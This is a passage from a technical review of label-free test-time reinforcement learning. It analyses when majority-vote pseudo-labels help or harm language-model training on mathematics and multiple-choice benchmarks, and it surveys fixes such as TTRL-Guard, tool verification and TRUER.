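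Two other groups reproduced the main results while proposing alternatives to the vote, so neither had a reason to favor it. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) ran majority voting on seven models with three random seeds each and found an average gain of 20.4 points over 42 model-benchmark pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost accuracy on GPQA in their runs too, from 23.5% to 21.2%. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the vote with self-certainty as a reward on three Qwen models. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, the vote beat self-certainty by 8.0, 4.8 and 6.2 points on the three models.

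Much of the gain on MATH-500 probably came from repairing expression failures. Zuo and colleagues split the benchmark by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of the five levels. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so a model averaging 2,339 on easy problems was probably running on after it had finished or failing to finish at all. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. With greedy decoding, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.6% to 84.2% on MATH-500, while the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 83.6%. On AMC and AIME, however, TTRL scored well above that version (67.5% against 53.0% on AMC), so it did more there than restore what instruction tuning provides, though it had also trained on those same questions dozens of times.

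To see how much the missing labels mattered, Zuo and colleagues also trained the 7B model on MATH-500 with the correct answers, and its accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with the vote. When they trained the model on one benchmark and tested it on the others, accuracy rose there too, so it had not just memorised its majority answers. Results are more mixed in experiments that train and test on separate questions. Wilson and colleagues compiled results from several papers and computed what fraction of the gain from gold rewards each label-free method recovered. Voting recovered 98% for Qwen2.5-3B but 69% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Self-Rewarded Training, another method based on majority votes, recovered between 55% and 100% in four experiments.

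### When wrong answers scatter

On AIME 2024, the first majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on only 37% of the questions, yet its accuracy tripled. Zuo and colleagues explain this with the "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong response receives the correct reward, 0, because its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. A wrong vote therefore gives incorrect rewards only to responses that match it and to correct responses.

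In the example with five A's, two B's and one C, if B is right, seven of the eight responses get the wrong reward. Suppose instead that two responses give A, one gives the right answer B, and the other five give five different wrong answers. A still wins the vote, but only three responses get the wrong reward, and training correctly makes the five scattered errors less likely. The base model's answers on AIME were about this scattered. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, and 92% of the rewards matched the gold rewards at the start.

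The 92% figure overstates how good the reward is. The model was right on about 13% of its attempts at AIME, so a reward that gave 0 to every response would have matched the gold reward about 87% of the time. Training depends on which responses get a positive advantage, and on the 63% of questions with a wrong vote, every response with a positive advantage was wrong. Because wrong answers are scattered, few responses to those questions give the wrong top answer, which limits the damage but provides no information about the right answer.

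Wrong answers sometimes cluster instead of scattering. Mehrish and Vascon call this concentrated error, where a systematic mistake becomes the most common answer and correct derivations remain a minority. Wu, Tan and colleagues, whose paper is also titled *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that correct answers are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. Wrong votes cannot scatter widely on multiple-choice questions with only three wrong options, which may be one reason for the weak results on GPQA. Weighting votes by confidence sometimes helps there. When Mehrish and Vascon weighted each vote by the response's average log-probability, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 23.5% to 36.2% on GPQA instead of falling. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the same weighting did much worse than plain voting (19.2% versus 27.6%).

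### The majority itself improves

Scattered errors explain why wrong votes do limited harm, but not how a model can end up better than its own votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training raised maj@64, the share of questions on which the majority of 64 samples is right, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only made the model give its most frequent answer to each question more often, maj@64 would have stayed at 66.4%, and accuracy per sample would have climbed from 47% to at most 66.4%. Instead, a net 94 of the 500 questions went from a wrong majority to a right one, and average accuracy per sample after training was higher than maj@64 before training.

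Zuo and colleagues point out that the votes keep improving because the model casting them improves. This explains the later rounds, but not how a wrong majority first becomes right, since the vote on that question rewards the wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the information needed to correct it must come from other questions. Earlier analyses, including one by He and colleagues, treated majority voting one question at a time, which leaves no way for such transfer to happen.

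If a model often rambles past its answer or forgets to state it clearly, majority votes on easy questions will reward the responses that finish properly. The model will then finish properly more often on hard questions too, which may let the program that extracts answers read a right answer it would previously have missed. This requires only that a habit learned on one question carries over to another.

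### One update for the whole batch

All the questions in a batch share one GRPO update, so Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a question's answers comes from that question's own gradient (the direction that its rewards favour). They took a small step along that gradient and recorded how much the model's output on the question changed, then measured the change in its output on the same question after a step along another question's gradient. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the question's own gradient had only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much effect as another question's.

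A question's own influence is therefore small in a large batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output for two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a batch size of 64. With eight questions per batch, the shares were 3% to 30%. So a wrong vote in a large batch has almost no direct effect on its own question, whose output changes mostly because of the combined gradients from the other questions.

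Wilson and colleagues examined this in the first training batch of their main experiment, in which Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 16 responses to each of 256 questions. Of the questions with at least one right and one wrong response, 76 had a wrong majority. The majority-vote update, computed from the whole batch, would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of these 76. For each of them, Wilson and colleagues also split up the cosine between the update and the direction that the correct labels would favour (1 means the directions are identical, −1 opposite). The question's own mislabelled term contributed 0.007, while the other questions contributed 0.075, compared with 0.074 if every label had been gold. These figures are predictions from the gradient for a very small step, not accuracy measured after training.

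### Shrinkage and misdirection

The remaining question is when the errors of many wrong votes cancel out. Wilson and colleagues answer it by writing the majority-vote update as a part along the gold update plus a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E

Here G_vote and G_gold are the updates that the two rewards produce from the same responses. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. E is the misdirection, the part that points somewhere else. If R is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, the cosine between the two updates is

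cos = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

Shrinkage alone leaves the cosine at 1, so it acts like a lower learning rate. Only misdirection changes the update's direction. At the start of training, Qwen3-4B-Base had β = −0.055 (the vote's update went slightly further in the gold direction than the gold reward's did) and R = 0.43, which gives a cosine of 0.93, or an angle of about 22 degrees. After 20 training steps, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24, which gives an angle of 14 degrees.

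Whether R is large depends on how the individual errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in random directions add up to an arrow about 10 long, because most of them cancel. If they all point the same way, the sum is 100 long. Wilson and colleagues call the degree to which label errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction their coherence, and measure it by the average alignment ρ between pairs of questions. Their formula for the misdirection is

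R² = ε (s_e / s_g)² · (1 + (εB − 1) ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) ρ_g)

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction of them whose majority vote is wrong. s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of an error and of a gold gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g are their coherences.

Suppose the error rate ε is 0.3 throughout, the errors are as long as the gold gradients, the gold coherence is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. If the errors have no coherence, a batch of 256 questions gives R = 0.22 (an angle of 13 degrees) and a batch of 10,000 gives R = 0.04 (2 degrees). If the errors have a coherence of 0.04, the same batch sizes give R = 0.45 (24 degrees) and R = 0.42 (23 degrees). A larger batch therefore averages out most of the incoherent error but little of the coherent error.

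The measured errors were of the harmless kind. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the coherence of the gold gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 on those where it was wrong. The coherence of the vote's errors was 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about what Wilson and colleagues got by assigning rewards at random. The wrong votes pushed the model towards largely unrelated mistakes.

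### Random and shared errors

To confirm that the structure of the errors matters, not their number, Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gold labels. In one version, they flipped 20% of the rewards at random. A right response then earns 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so the expected gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1. Subtracting the group average leaves only this gap. The expected update therefore has the same direction as the gold update and 60% of its length. In general, with a flip rate of ε, it is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update.

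In the other version, they flipped the same share of rewards, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones on every question. These errors all push the model towards shorter responses.

Comparing the resulting directions takes some care. Even two gold updates computed from different questions have a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and corrected for this noise:

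c = X / √(Y Z)

X is the cosine between the update under the tested reward on one half and the gold update on the other. Y is the cosine between the gold updates on the two halves, and Z is the cosine between the tested reward's updates on the two halves. For the majority vote on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X, Y and Z are 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, so c is 0.997. A c of 1 means that the two rewards would push the model in the same direction given unlimited questions, though sampling error can take the estimate slightly above 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, all computed from the same responses.

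| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Error coherence | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, random flips | 20.4% | 0.001 | 1.011 |
| Gold, flips by length rule | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.287 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Random vote (matches one randomly chosen response) | 18.9% | 0.006 | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.054 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.049 | 0.902 |
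| Response length | – | 0.014 | −0.415 |

With the length rule at 31%, c fell to −0.129, so training would on balance have moved away from the gold direction. Random flips at the same rate left c at about 1. For the majority vote, c was 1 within the margin of error on all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested, which came from two families and had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

However, coherence alone does not determine how the rewards rank. The learned reward model (a separate network trained on human preferences) made more coherent errors than the length rule, yet its update stayed much closer to gold. The formula allows for this because it also depends on the size of the errors, so "error coherence, not error rate" is an incomplete summary of it.

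Self-certainty also did worse on some models than it appears from the table. After Wilson and colleagues adjusted for response length, c was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.79 and 0.76 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. A reward for confidence favours confident responses to every question, and this common preference makes its errors coherent. The low Llama figures are consistent with the small gains Agarwal and colleagues got from training a Llama model to lower its entropy.

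In *TTRV*, Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025) trained models that take images and text, and rewarded each answer by its share of the sampled answers. They argue that a winner-takes-all vote gives a strong and misleading signal when the top answer is wrong, and report that their graded reward did better. A random vote gives each answer the same graded reward on average. In the mathematics experiment, however, the random vote pointed slightly further from gold than the plain vote did, because it favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right. Both findings could hold, because half of the 16 *TTRV* datasets test image recognition, where wrong answers may concentrate on a few similar categories.

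### Where the gradient argument stops

All of these comparisons cover only questions with both right and wrong responses. Wilson and colleagues left out the rest because a gold reward gives no update on them. In the first batch, this removed 92 of the 256 questions, and the reported figures imply that none of the 92 had a right response among its 16. The vote still trains on such questions. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, R rose from 0.43 to 0.75 and the vote's update became 62% longer than the gold update. Their estimate of c hardly changed (0.985), so these errors also seem to cancel in a large enough batch, but at practical batch sizes the vote is noisier than the headline figures suggest.

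A fuller test is to train with each reward and compare the models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a pool of 29,000 mathematics problems, once with gold rewards and once with majority votes, using the same 256 questions at each step in both runs. At step 20, they tested both models on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. Training on votes raised the accuracy of a single sample by 23.7 points, about nine tenths of the 26.2-point gain from gold rewards. But it raised maj@64 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from gold rewards, which raised it to 84.5%.

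On the 134 hardest problems, the untrained model had a wrong majority on 66. After 20 steps of training with the vote, 13 of these (20%) had a correct one, compared with 7% from drawing new samples alone. Three of the other 68 went from a correct majority to a wrong one. Since the model never trained on these problems, the corrections must have come through the shared parameters. Maj@64 on all of MATH-500 rose by 2.5 points, far less than the 18.8 points that prompted the inquiry. The two gains are not directly comparable, because TTRL trains on the test questions themselves and started from a model with more to correct. The gradient results show that transfer between questions occurs, but not that it produced all of TTRL's gain.

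It is unclear why gold training stays ahead if the two updates agree so closely at each step. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so noise within a step is probably not the cause. Errors may instead build up from step to step. Wilson and colleagues compared the vote's errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine of 0.03 between them, versus 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold updates. The errors therefore point slightly in the same direction, and their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of random errors would. Nine steps are too few to tell whether this continues.

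The training evidence is also narrow, since it comes from a single model trained for 26 steps, with two runs per reward. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They also did not analyse the phase after about step 15, when the entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply.

Their account also predicts that voting should fail when a batch contains many problems on which the model makes the same mistake. For example, a model that computes the average speed of a return trip by averaging the two speeds will do so on every problem of that type, so the wrong votes reinforce that method instead of canceling. Repeating the same questions should also cause trouble, because each question's error has many chances to accumulate. TTRL does this on AIME, with 30 questions and 80 rounds, and drawing batches from so few questions gives each one more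 influence over its own answers. The theory is therefore weakest for TTRL's most striking result.

Old votes are worse than new ones, even when they are about as accurate. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with the untrained model's majority answers, which were right on 33% of the questions, while the current model's were right on 35%. The old labels gave only 63% of the gold update, and the current ones gave 98%. TTRL's practice of voting again in every round therefore has a benefit beyond label accuracy.

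### Comparison with the experiment on images

Wrong pseudo-labels also did little harm when Press and colleagues adapted an image classifier only on pictures that it had initially misclassified and kept 85% of the gain. Both results depend on parameters that all examples share. An update with the wrong target on one example can still help on others if the examples have a common problem that the update can correct. For the images, that problem was the same noise on every picture, and for the language models it may have been largely badly finished responses. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the program could read an answer in only 67% of responses at the first step, but in 84% by step 8 of the gold run. An unreadable response gets a reward of 0 whether the label is right or wrong, so even a wrong vote trains the model to state its answer clearly.

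The explanations rest on different measurements. Press and colleagues tracked where the images lay in the network's internal representation, while Wilson and colleagues tracked directions of change in the parameters. The training signals also differ. When the wrong answer is in first place and the right answer is in second, lowering the entropy can raise the probability of both, but training on a majority vote always lowers the probability of the right answer.

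The image experiment was also a harder test, because it started with no correct pseudo-labels, while about a third of the votes in Wilson and colleagues' batch were right and supplied much of the common direction. One of their measurements suggests that the wrong votes would have helped by themselves. On questions with a wrong majority, the gradients from the vote had a coherence of 0.009, slightly more than the gold gradients on the same questions (0.007), while the differences between the vote and gold gradients had almost no coherence. So even with wrong labels, these questions pushed the model in a common direction, roughly the same direction as the right labels would have. A direct counterpart of the image experiment would train a language model only on such questions and test it on new ones, counting unreadable responses separately to measure how much of any gain comes from format.

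## How training locks a question into a wrong majority answer

Wrong votes may do little harm in a large batch, because training on any one question has little effect on the model's answers to it. The effect is larger in test-time adaptation in the strict sense, where the model trains repeatedly on a small set of questions. If a wrong answer starts slightly ahead on one of these questions, it can keep gaining until nearly every sample gives it.

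### Why the leading answer gains

Take one multiple-choice question by itself. The model has a logit for each option, and the logits determine the options' probabilities. In the notation of Hwang and colleagues, one majority-vote update changes the logit of option a in proportion to

ξ_a = (N_a / G) · (1[a = L] − f)

Here G is the number of sampled answers, N_a is the number that gave answer a, L is the most frequent answer, and f is L's share of the samples. The term 1[a = L] is 1 for the most frequent answer and 0 for the others. If eight samples give A five times, B twice and C once, f is 0.625, and the changes are +0.234 for A, −0.156 for B and −0.078 for C. The formula doesn't depend on the correct answer, so A rises whether it is right or wrong.

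The leading answer sometimes loses the vote. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.4, and each group has three samples. A wins two to one in 43.2% of groups and loses two to one in 28.8%. The other 28% are unanimous and change nothing. Leaving out the step size, each win for A widens the gap between the two logits by 0.44, and each loss narrows it by the same amount. On average, the gap grows by 0.064 per update. If A's probability reaches 0.7, the average growth rises to 0.112.

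Hwang and colleagues prove that, with three or more samples per group, the most probable answer gains on every other answer on average, however many options there are. The main step of the proof pairs each possible vote with the one in which two answers, A and B, swap counts. A vote of five for A and two for B widens the gap between them exactly as much as the reverse vote narrows it, but when A is more probable than B, the vote that favours A happens more often.

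### The race between two close answers

Near a tie, chance matters more than this average gain. In the three-sample example, a single vote moves the gap by about seven times the average growth. The runner-up can therefore win a few early votes, take the lead and then benefit from the same advantage. Hwang and colleagues derive the probability that it does:

P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ(ζ / (√η σ̄))

ζ is the initial gap between the two leading logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. η is the effective step size, the learning rate multiplied by how strongly the parameters affect the gap. σ̄ is the accumulated noise of the votes, in which early votes count for more because later updates amplify their effect. Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds x, which is 0.50 for x = 0, 0.16 for x = 1 and 0.02 for x = 2. All the inputs are available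 before training. The formula is exact only in the limit of small steps, and when several answers are close to a tie, a version with independent normal noise for each of them applies.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the law with a question that has ten options, two of them nearly tied for the lead. They simulated training with eight samples per update and a step size of 0.02, and the runner-up won in 30% of the runs, as the formula predicts. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the last change of leader came long before the median run locked in. The simulation gave each option its own independent logit and did not use a language model.

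If the runner-up wins with probability 0.30, the initial gap was 0.52 times the noise. A step size four times smaller would halve the noise, and the runner-up would win only about 15% of the time. With a step size four times larger, it would win about 40% of the time. A smaller step size makes the result more predictable, but it also makes a wrong result more likely when the initial leader is wrong.

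### How the trailing answers affect the race

All the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one option's logit also moves the others. Suppose B and D lead, C trails, and the parameters that control C's logit affect B's more than D's. C rarely wins a vote, so training keeps lowering its logit, and each time B's logit falls a little more than D's.

The effect is small at each step but always has the same sign. Compare a group with four B's, three D's and one C to a group with three B's, four D's and one C. The direct effects on the gap between B and D are +0.44 and −0.44, which cancel, but C's logit falls by 0.0625 both times. D can therefore win even if B starts ahead and neither has better luck with the votes. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover and add it to the formula:

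P(runner-up wins) = Φᶜ((ζ + S) / (√η σ̄))

S is the spillover accumulated over training, and it is negative when it favours the runner-up. Spillover also changes σ̄ slightly. Smaller steps reduce the noise but leave S about the same, so at low learning rates, spillover through the shared parameters largely determines which answer wins when the top two are close.

To test the formula, Hwang and colleagues trained three small instruction-tuned models, each on 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The prompt ended just before the answer letter, so each answer was a single token. In the main experiments, each run trained a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter) on one question until one letter reached a probability of 0.95. Before training, they measured how the ten logits would move together and used those measurements to simulate each run 2,000 times.

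The table gives Brier scores for predictions of whether the initial leader would win. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The table includes only runs in which the result was in doubt and a check before training indicated that no third option would catch the two leaders.

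| Model | Runs | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2,256 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1,164 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 416 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

The formula did about as well as a coin flip on the two smallest models when it left out spillover, but nearly matched the simulation with spillover included. Neither the formula nor the simulation used constants fitted to the outcomes, yet the simulation beat a statistical model that Hwang and colleagues had fitted to those outcomes using the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The predicted probabilities ranked the runs well but were somewhat too extreme for the two smallest models and too cautious for the 7B model.

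For the 1.5B model, the initial leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Training corrects these errors if the runner-up overtakes the leader, but nothing in the process favours the right answer. Hwang and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find the questions whose outcome is still open and labelling those. Their analysis doesn't cover answers that follow long reasoning, where many different texts lead to the same answer.

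### The period in which a right answer can recover

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions through ordinary TTRL, with free-form answers and full reasoning. They trained three models on four mathematics benchmarks and recorded the majority answer to each question each time it came up in training.

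On the MATH-500 questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never in the last third. Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. In this window, the right answer still appears in a sizeable minority of samples and can win some votes. Afterwards it nearly disappears from the samples and rarely starts winning the vote again.

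Without labels, we can't measure how often a model samples the right answer, but we can track whether its majority answer is still changing. Lin and colleagues define the flip rate as the fraction of the last five updates in which a question's majority answer changed. If the majority answers are A, B, A, A, A and A, the answer changed in two of the five updates, so the flip rate is 0.4. In their runs, the flip rate rose early and then fell, and accuracy dropped only after the flip rate had fallen. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed.

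The flip rate is a warning that an answer is taking over, but it doesn't indicate whether that answer is wrong, because it also rises and then falls when a right answer beats a close competitor.

TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses this signal in three ways:

1. It reduces a question's rewards while its majority answer is unstable. A flip rate of 0.4 multiplies them by 0.8.
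2. While the flip rate is above 0.3, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least eight of the 32 training samples, so that training doesn't eliminate it at once.
3. Once a contested question settles on an answer with more than half the samples, it skips 70% of that question's updates, for at most a quarter of the questions at a time.

The table shows the average accuracy of a single sample over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

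| Model | Before training | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

These gains are useful but modest. The headline improvement of 54% is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, or two or three more correct answers out of 30. SCOPE, an earlier method that weights votes by confidence, did slightly better on the Llama model (29.6%). Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their settings need tuning for each dataset, and that the method helps most when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%.

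Their count of damaged questions is less reliable. Across their runs, 21.6% of questions ended up "degraded" and only 0.7% "learned", a ratio of 31 to 1. But a question counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, so one that rises from 40% to 95% is classed as "marginal stable". The initial accuracy is also an average over the first three checkpoints, which may already include some of the gains from training.

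For the Llama model on MATH-500, the figures are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the questions as degraded, with an average loss of 63 points, and 36.4% as always wrong. Even if every other question did as well as its category allows, the trained model could reach only about 45%, yet they report 52.1%. Their measurements are probably right about the direction of the process, but not about how many questions it affects.

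### Biased majorities and unlucky samples

A vote can be wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate mathematically. The model may favour a wrong answer, so that even a vote over unlimited samples would be wrong. They call this population-majority bias. Or the model may favour the right answer but happen to give a wrong one more often in a particular group, which they call finite-rollout variation. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote is wrong is

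U = B + (1 − 2B) V

B is 1 if the model's favoured answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the sampled group's majority answer differs from the favoured answer. The formula gives V when B is 0 and 1 − V when B is 1.

Suppose again that the model gives its favoured answer 60% of the time. Increasing the number of samples from five to 65 cuts the share of wrong labels from 32% to about 5% if that answer is right, but raises it from 68% to about 95% if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues emphasise that more samples can't correct a biased majority. More samples can also make the labels worse, because the label on such a question is right only when the favoured answer happens to lose the vote, which happens less often as the number of samples grows. A larger group also gives the runner-up fewer chances in the race that Hwang and colleagues describe.

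Wang and colleagues conclude that a biased majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision. If 60% of a model's answers to one question are A and 40% are B, the samples look the same whether A or B is correct. A method that uses only those samples has to treat both cases alike, so anything it does to protect a correct majority also protects a wrong one. Training on other questions may help indirectly by changing the shared parameters, but the votes on a question don't show whether it has helped.

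They therefore try to limit only the harm from sampling variation. Their method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and makes more cautious updates when the vote on a question is close. Across six benchmarks and five models, it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hi-TTRL* that GRPO gives the largest advantages to the weakest majorities when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of 16 responses match the majority answer, each gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.58 if twelve match. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC questions, groups in which the top answer had less than a quarter of the samples were common early in training. These groups had the largest advantages, and wrong responses were rewarded most often in them.

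Hi-TTRL first samples half of a question's group of answers. If they agree too little, the model writes the rest from openings to which it assigns especially high probability. If they agree too much, it writes the rest from more varied openings. This improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 7.4, 2.7 and 1.5 points over TTRL for three models. Because the openings come from the model's own probabilities, the method can strengthen a weak majority without making its answer more likely to be right.

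### Checking answers with tools

The most direct way to correct a biased majority is to check the answers with something other than the model's votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts for more in the vote. Suppose five samples agree on a wrong answer and three on the right one, and a verified solution counts as four votes. If two of the right solutions and none of the wrong ones pass the check, the right answer wins by nine votes to five.

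For five models, the method's average accuracy across AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than TTRL's. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on the easiest level and 2.0 on the hardest. Liao and colleagues also found that wrong majorities were much more common on harder problems, so the check had more to correct.

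This check probably catches errors in calculation better than errors in method, because the program follows the solution's reasoning. In the earlier average-speed problem, for example, a program that averages the two speeds will also return 45 and confirm the wrong answer. A verifier that solved the problem independently would avoid this, but could make its own mistakes. The approach also works only where a program can test an answer. Liao and colleagues extended it to logic puzzles, which a program can also solve.

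### Learning when the majority is wrong

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, use correct answers to a separate set of questions instead of a tool. To see how much room there was for improvement, they compared pass@32 with maj@32. After majority-vote training, pass@32 was higher, most clearly for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC. On the questions in this gap, the model can still produce the right answer, but the majority answer is wrong.

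In the paper's example, 18 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right answer, and 4 give other wrong answers. A correction has to stop rewarding the 18 and, if possible, start rewarding the 10.

TRUER does this with a rectifier, a small language model that scores solutions from 0 to 9. Shen and colleagues train it on questions with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong solutions that gave the majority answer and to right solutions in the minority. They then freeze it and use it on questions without labels. The rectifier first checks a solution that gives the most frequent answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the rectifier checks the second most frequent answer in the same way. If neither passes, every response gets a reward of 0, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

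The table gives pass@32 after training and the share of individual rewards that agreed with the correct answer. All rows use a Qwen3-4B rectifier.

| Model and questions | pass@32, majority vote | pass@32, TRUER | pass@32, gold reward | Correct rewards, majority vote | Correct rewards, TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 77.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 89.2 |
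| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 61.4 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 87.7 | 97.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 91.6 | 75.7 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 50.0 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 89.5 |

The two Llama rows suggest that lock-in can be extensive. After majority-vote training, 32 samples contained no right answer on a third of the MATH-500 questions and half of the AMC questions, compared with 8% and 5% after training with gold rewards. Gold training may have added some right answers that the untrained model never gave, so the difference may overstate the loss. But it is consistent with what Lin and colleagues saw in a smaller Llama model, where right answers fell from a large minority to almost none. The Qwen2.5-Math row shows little sign of lock-in, so the severity depends on the model.

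Single-sample accuracy also improved in all nine of Shen and colleagues' comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 56.1% with majority voting to 59.4% on AMC, and from 20.2% to 24.8% on AIME 2024.

The special training matters because, on responses from a model trained by majority vote, the rectifier accepted 52% of wrong answers before that training and 18% afterwards. It also rejects some right answers. When Shen and colleagues applied both kinds of reward to the same 92,160 responses, TRUER cut wrongly rewarded responses by 73% but withheld rewards from more right ones, so total errors fell only from 5,100 to 3,365. If the rectifier keeps rejecting both answers to a question, the model gets no reward signal from that question and may stay wrong.

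TRUER uses some labels. On MATH-500, Shen and colleagues set aside 130 of the 500 questions, with their answers, to develop the rectifier. One rectifier trained only on MATH questions also improved the Llama model on AMC, but both sets are competition mathematics. Rectifiers remain untested in subjects with few labels, where label-free training would be most useful.

### When wrong votes cancel and when they accumulate

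These results seem to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors of wrong votes largely cancel across a batch. The experiments differ in how many questions share each update and how often each question is repeated.

| Experiment | Questions in the training set | Questions per update | Visits to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, single questions | 1 | 1 | Every update until lock-in |
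| Lin and colleagues, AIME | 30 | 8 | 60 |
| Lin and colleagues, MATH-500 | 500 | 8 | 30 |
| Wilson and colleagues | About 29,000 | 256 | Mostly none or one |

Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps on at most 6,656 of their questions, so a wrong majority vote usually affected the model's answers to that question only once, and weakly. Lin and colleagues used eight questions per update, which gives each question far more influence over its own answers, and they trained on each question 30 or 60 times.

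A simplified calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose a question's own wrong vote pushes its answers with strength 1 in the same direction at every visit, while the rest of the batch pushes with strength 4 in unrelated directions. After n visits, the question's own pushes add up to n and the others to about 4√n, so the wrong vote has the larger effect after 16 visits. If the rest of the batch has strength 250, this takes 62,500 visits. The calculation leaves out the useful direction that right votes share, which can correct a wrong majority, and the errors that other questions repeat in a small set.

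Sharing parameters with more questions doesn't prevent lock-in by itself. Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of 2 to 64 MMLU-Pro questions together. In sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68% of the questions, compared with an expected 83% with separate training, so the other questions changed many outcomes. The simulation predicted which letters would become more common overall. Questions that settled early pushed the others toward their own winning letters, right or wrong. Such shared errors don't cancel out, though this effect may be specific to single-letter answers.

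Training on other questions can still correct a wrong majority, but it may have to raise the right answer before the question's own votes eliminate it. Zuo and colleagues trained a base model on each MATH-500 question ten times, yet many of its wrong majorities became right, probably because it quickly made improvements that help on many questions, such as finishing its answers properly. The instruction-tuned Llama models had fewer errors of that kind to fix. After lock-in, correction no longer seems possible. In the sets that Hwang and colleagues kept training on for 300 updates, the answer never changed for any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

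## Training for consistency across samples, rephrasings and related questions

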